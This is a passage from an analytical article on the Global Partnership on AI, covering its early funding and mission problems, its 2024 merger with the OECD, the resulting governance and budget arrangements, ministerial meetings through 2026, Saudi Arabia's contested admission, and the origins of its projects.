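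The second fault was funding. To attract members, GPAI's founders had let them expect that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind. According to Brookings, the resulting uncertainty led to frequent staff turnover and slowed the early work, though the commentary gives no figures for either. It estimates that a new international body needs at least US$5 million to US$7 million a year, guaranteed for five years, and calls it "nearly impossible" for governments to fund a centre in another country. Britain and Singapore did fund projects in Montréal, so it was possible, but the short list of donors suggests that few governments were willing or able.

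The third and most serious fault was confusion about GPAI's purpose. Many experts believed that they had joined to advise on policy. The United States and some large European countries insisted that governments would make policy in places such as the OECD and the European Commission, and that GPAI should supply practical tools to carry it out. According to the commentary, this misunderstanding frustrated the experts and led to "a dearth of useful outputs". Meanwhile, the OECD attracted experts who wanted practical results by producing a definition of AI, a framework for classifying AI systems and a programme for tracking AI incidents.

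The 2022 annual report supports much of this account. Its recommendations extend to data protection law and economic regulation, well beyond the role that governments had in mind. But a confused mission does not explain why two projects were not put into practice after the experts had finished their part. The portal for small firms was the sort of practical tool that governments had asked for, yet they had not deployed it either. The social media experts had a specific proposal but no company willing to carry it out.

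Wyckoff and three co-authors later argued against consolidating global AI governance and in favour of a network of separate bodies, in *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025). This is in slight tension with his support for merging GPAI into the OECD's work, although merging two bodies that already shared a host would leave most of the network in place. Because he co-wrote it, the article cannot serve as a second, independent opinion on GPAI.

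### The case in GPAI's favour

Brookings considers the near doubling of membership GPAI's clearest success and credits the diplomatic vision of Canada and France. They had brought countries as different as Argentina, India and Senegal into a group committed to common principles when international cooperation was under strain. An article published by CIRSD, an international relations think tank, described GPAI as perhaps the international AI organisation with the strongest state-level support.

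By March 2024, CEIMIA counted 203 international partnerships in its projects, 35 of them with organisations in low- and middle-income countries, counting only those that contributed money or other resources. The data justice project, for example, worked with 12 organisations across Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania, which tested its guidance locally. These partners gave GPAI's projects a wider reach than its membership suggests.

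Membership is a weaker sign of support than it may appear, because joining cost governments little and did not oblige them to use the experts' work. These terms helped GPAI grow but left it without a dependable budget.

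## The 2024 merger with the OECD and the record since

GPAI's Secretariat worked at the OECD under an agreement between Canada, France and the OECD that was due to end in December 2023. Talks on a new agreement failed that year, and the members supported a six-month extension, to 30 June 2024. This account comes from the concept note of 26 June 2024 that set out the merger. The note does not explain why the talks failed. GPAI's Secretariat wrote it at the members' request, and the staff who did so worked for the OECD and had a stake in the outcome, but the members made the decisions it records.

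### How the members chose the merger

At the New Delhi summit in December 2023, ministers welcomed a proposal for a small working group on GPAI's future. The group began with 18 members and met five times between January and May 2024. On 7 March it gave the Executive Council two options. GPAI could keep its governing bodies and move the Secretariat out of the OECD, or it could form a joint body with the OECD under the GPAI name. The Executive Council chose the joint body the same day.

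A separate Secretariat would have been consistent with the ministers' recent promise to protect GPAI's independence, but members would have had to find a host and a budget in less than four months. The note contains no estimate of the cost, so it is hard to tell how realistic the option was.

The details were not settled until the last week of the extension. The Executive Council accepted the plan on 4 June on condition that the role of the expertise centres be clarified. One member then asked for clearer wording on equal treatment and control of the budget. The council approved the final version on 26 June and gave ministers two days to comment in writing, with silence counting as consent.

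Ministers met in New Delhi on 3 and 4 July. In their declaration (GPAI, 2024), they recalled that promise and announced the merger, which they called an "integrated partnership with the OECD".

The new partnership had 44 member countries, according to the OECD's announcement (2024), and the European Union also took part. Six of the countries were outside the OECD: Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. GPAI had 28 member countries before the merger, so the other 16 joined automatically as OECD members. They had all accepted the OECD AI Principles. But the merger reduced the share of non-OECD countries from about a fifth to a seventh, just after ministers had promised to seek more low- and middle-income members.

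### Who decides now

| Body | Who takes part | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Council | Ministers from all members, normally once a year | Gives broad direction and endorses the Plenary's decisions |
| Plenary | All members, at least twice a year | Approves the work programme, budget, publications and new members |
| Steering Group | Interested members, stakeholder groups, the three centres and the co-chairs of expert groups | Prepares proposals, roughly every month, but takes no decisions |
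| Expert community | GPAI's experts and the OECD's own network of AI experts | Advises members and works on projects |

The Plenary decides by consensus, so one member can block a publication or an applicant. Under the old rules, a two-thirds majority could override an objection to a project or a new member. Business, trade unions, civil society and the technical community attend as observers and have no vote.

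According to the note, members will have "equal footing", and citizens of all member countries will be able to apply for jobs in the Secretariat. Equal footing means that Senegal has the same rights in the Plenary as France. However, the partnership follows OECD rules of procedure, and its budget is part of the overall OECD budget, which OECD members adopt. Countries outside the OECD therefore have an equal say in the partnership's plans, but not in the OECD itself, which pays for most of them.

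The choice of chairs is a better sign of equality, because each pair has included one country from outside the OECD. India and Slovakia shared the post for the rest of 2024, and Serbia and Slovakia shared it in 2025. Korea and Singapore took over in 2026, according to IANS's *S. Korean science minister co-chairs global AI partnership meeting in India* (2026). The note does not require a chair from outside the OECD after 2025.

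### Two procedures and two brands

Most reports under the GPAI name now follow the OECD's way of working:

1. The Secretariat drafts an outline with the relevant experts.
2. The Steering Group and then the Plenary comment on it.
3. The Secretariat writes the full text in consultation with the experts.
4. The Plenary approves the text and releases it for publication with the GPAI and OECD logos.

Until 2024 the experts alone were responsible for their reports. Government approval may give a report more weight, as it does for the IPCC's summaries, but each member can now insist on weaker wording.

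The experts and centres can still run projects outside the official programme. These appear under an "affiliated" brand with its own logo, so readers can tell them apart from work that governments have approved. Organisers inform members through the Secretariat, and members have three weeks to comment. The note does not specify what happens if a member objects. The partnership's budget does not cover these projects, which the OECD now calls GPAI Associated Projects.

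The centres gained seats on the Steering Group, observer status in the Plenary and a way to try out ideas without first getting 44 governments to agree. But they lost their central place in GPAI's work. The Secretariat now coordinates the experts, and a centre's results carry the main GPAI brand only if the Plenary approves them. These changes partly address the complaint that Canada and France controlled the substance of GPAI's work.

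The 2024–25 *Rapport d'activités* of CEIMIA, the Montréal centre, describes the division as a strength because it combines consensus-based policy work with more exploratory projects. The centre has concentrated more on the exploratory projects since the merger. An annual report to partners and funders is unlikely to include complaints, so this is weak evidence of how the centre's staff saw the change.

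### What the merger did to the budget

Each member used to contribute €54,000 to GPAI's Secretariat. OECD countries now pay no separate fee, because the Secretariat relies mainly on the OECD's core budget, to which they already contribute. Members outside the OECD pay €20,000 a year, 63% less than before.

| Case | Calculation | Yearly total |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 members before the merger | 29 × €54,000 | €1,566,000 |
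| The six members outside the OECD in 2024 | 6 × €20,000 | €120,000 |
| The eight members outside the OECD since February 2026 | 8 × €20,000 | €160,000 |

These totals are only illustrative, because they assume that every member paid in full each year, although contributions before the merger were voluntary. They still show that fees can cover only a small part of the cost and that the OECD's core budget pays for most of it. The note does not include a figure for how much of that budget goes to the partnership.

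The Secretariat thus has a steadier source of money, which GPAI had lacked since its launch. But the experts' projects still depend on the centres' host countries and on outside sponsors. The plan does not include the pooled project fund that ministers supported in Tokyo in 2022. The country that chairs the Council pays for its meeting.

### Belgrade, and a summit planned for Bratislava

The first Plenary took place on 12 and 13 November 2024, and ministers met in Belgrade on 4 December. According to the meeting record from GPAI (2025), all delegations supported the text of a declaration, but one needed more time for internal approval. EU governments completed their own approval on 19 December, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2024). Serbia's science ministry announced the declaration's formal adoption on 26 December, the Serbian news agency Tanjug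 (2024) reported.

The negotiations were an early test of consensus in the larger group. In July, GPAI's ministers had reaffirmed UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI alongside the OECD's. When a delegation suggested mentioning UNESCO's text in Belgrade, the chair replied that members did not fully agree on it, and the declaration left it out. In another written comment, a delegation set out its understanding of the word "gender". The record does not identify the countries involved.

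The declaration (GPAI, 2024) lists subjects for future work, including employment, data protection, biotechnology and sustainable agriculture. It contains no deadlines or sums of money. Ministers also confirmed that the body's name was still GPAI, "to remove any ongoing uncertainty".

Ministers met again in Paris on 9 February 2025, the day before France's AI Action Summit. France had invited 20 other countries, including Romania, according to Outsourcing Today's *Minister Bogdan Ivan spoke before over 50 ministers*. Romania's minister, Bogdan Ivan, called his participation a step towards joining the OECD. The merger has given countries that want to join the OECD a reason to take part in GPAI that is unrelated to its work on AI.

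The next Council was due to meet in Bratislava at the end of 2025. Slovakia told other EU governments in May that it would host a summit on 25 and 26 November, where ministers would adopt a "Bratislava Declaration" (Council of the European Union, *Global Partnership on AI Summit (Bratislava, 25-26 November 2025)*, 2025). Bratislava did host an AI forum that week. Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, lists the forum's main events as a high-level summit on AI, a ministerial meeting on AI in education and an OECD forum on education and skills. It does not mention the GPAI Council. The OECD's *GPAI Declarations* lists nothing after Belgrade, and neither source explains what became of the plan.

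### The 2026 Council and the United States

The Council met in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, more than 14 months after Belgrade. Josephine Teo of Singapore and Bae Kyunghoon of Korea chaired the meeting, which was held alongside the much larger AI Impact Summit hosted by India. It produced a summary by the two co-chairs, published by GPAI (2026). Under the concept note, the Council was expected to adopt "a statement or declaration" each year. A chairs' summary is weaker because it reports what ministers discussed and does not commit them to a negotiated text. Neither the summary nor the OECD's list shows whether members had tried to agree on a declaration.

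The "New Delhi Declaration" of February 2026 came from the AI Impact Summit, not from GPAI. Eighty-nine countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, supported it, according to MLex's *New Delhi Declaration unites US, EU, China behind India-led AI framework* (2026).

The OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* still lists the United States as a member. An American delegation attended the Belgrade Council, but in the last weeks of the Biden administration, so its attendance reveals little about present policy. The co-chairs' 2026 summary does not list the delegations. American support for the summit declaration shows that the United States would sign a broad text on AI, but not that it actively supports GPAI.

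The Plenary is even harder to follow. It is supposed to meet twice a year, but the latest meeting with a readily available public account was in November 2024, and that account is only a short item in the Belgrade record.

### Malta, Saudi Arabia and the condition on human rights

Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, bringing the membership to 46 countries and the European Union. Malta's Ministry for the Economy announced the country's acceptance on 13 February in *Malta joins the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026). Malta was an uncontroversial addition because it is an EU country, but Saudi Arabia's entry is harder to reconcile with GPAI's rules.

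Applicants must still show that they promote responsible AI "grounded in human rights" at home and abroad. Existing members decide on applications by consensus, so none can have maintained an objection to Saudi Arabia's admission. The application form goes to the members, and the co-chairs did not explain in their summary how members judged Saudi Arabia's record.

Rights groups had criticised that record in related settings. When Saudi Arabia hosted the UN's Internet Governance Forum in 2024, campaigners called this hypocrisy because the country was imprisoning people for decades over social media posts, Computer Weekly reported. The rights group ECDHR raised similar concerns after Saudi and Kuwaiti AI associations signed an agreement in July 2025. Its *Saudi Arabia and Kuwait’s AI Partnership* cited vague laws in both countries that make criticism of the government a crime. These objections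 bear directly on a condition that covers human rights at home, although they were not about GPAI.

Saudi Arabia is the first Arab member of GPAI and has submitted more than 60 policies to the OECD's AI observatory, the third-highest number in the world, according to Zawya's *Saudi Arabia becomes first Arab nation to join global AI partnership* (2026). Abdullah Alghamdi, the head of the Saudi data and AI authority, said that joining reflected the kingdom's leadership in responsible AI and would help extend the monitoring of AI risks to the Middle East. The co-chairs welcomed a greater diversity of regional perspectives "on the basis of shared values".

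This is a reasonable argument for including Saudi Arabia in international discussions of AI. But it does not show that the country met the human rights condition, because a government can submit many policies and still imprison its critics. The decision is also hard to reconcile with the founders' appeal to "shared democratic values".

### Which work is new

Much of what the OECD now presents as GPAI's work began elsewhere. The table covers the main projects from the 2026 summary and one from 2025. The last column is a judgement based on where each project started.

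| Project | Origin | Likely without the merger? |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking of national AI policies | OECD observatory, launched in 2020 | Yes |
| Catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI | OECD work on such tools, published in 2021 | Yes |
| Company reports under the Hiroshima code of conduct | G7 | Yes |
| Analysis of agentic AI, meaning systems that can carry out tasks with some independence | OECD research papers | Probably |
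| AI in agriculture | Priority of GPAI's ministers since 2023 | Less likely |
| Safety and Assurance of Generative AI (SAFE) | Project under the GPAI name | Less likely |
| AI policy toolkit for countries inside and outside GPAI | Not stated | Unclear |

The Hiroshima code is a voluntary set of commitments for organisations that develop advanced AI. The OECD planned to launch a reporting framework for it on 7 February 2025, according to its *Artificial intelligence update and media planner* (2025). GPAI's ministers now want more companies to take part, but the G7 started the process.

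The research on agentic AI shows how far the two programmes have merged. The OECD's *Agentic AI in organisations*, published in September 2026, draws on interviews with organisations that develop or use such systems. It belongs to the OECD's own series of AI papers, but the OECD also files it under GPAI. Counting such papers as results of the partnership would make the merger look more productive than it was, although members outside the OECD can now help choose the subjects and approve the results.

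The centres' projects are easier to attribute. The centres are supporting nine Associated Projects under the 2026 work plan, according to the OECD's *About the Centres of the GPAI Expert Community*. One gives developers of responsible AI systems access to expert mentors, and another helps public bodies share data safely. A network of laboratories studies AI in the workplace, a subject GPAI also studied in its first years. New projects for 2026 include datasets and models for a wider range of languages and cultures.

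New ideas come partly from a yearly innovation workshop. Brazil hosted the fourth on 19 and 20 May 2026, where 75 participants from more than 15 countries discussed AI literacy, international cooperation, control over data, and cultural and linguistic diversity, according to CEIMIA's *Innovation Workshop Associated with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026). CEIMIA, the lead organiser, calls itself a "neutral broker", but in the same release it promised to align its future work with Canada's coming AI strategy. In 2024–25, 86% of its projects had a partner from Quebec or elsewhere in Canada. The previous report put Canadian involvement at 56%, though the two figures may not measure the same thing.

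The best evidence of practical use comes from Weave, an open platform for electricity data that began before the merger. It appears to have grown out of the climate experts' call for shared data. CEIMIA developed it with the Centre for AI and Climate, using more than £1.2 million from the British government. Weave holds over two billion rows of smart-meter data from more than two million British homes, and people in over 40 countries have downloaded data from it. These figures are much stronger evidence than CEIMIA's claim that more than 60 organisations have "tested or adopted" its results, which does not separate trials from regular use. It is still unknown whether Weave has helped to cut emissions.

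### Scientific assessment outside GPAI

Other bodies now do the scientific work that Canada and France originally intended for the International Panel on AI. The International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews research on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. The UN has created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which is part of the UN system, as the IPCC is. Governments discuss policy in a separate forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly established in resolution 79/325, according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*.
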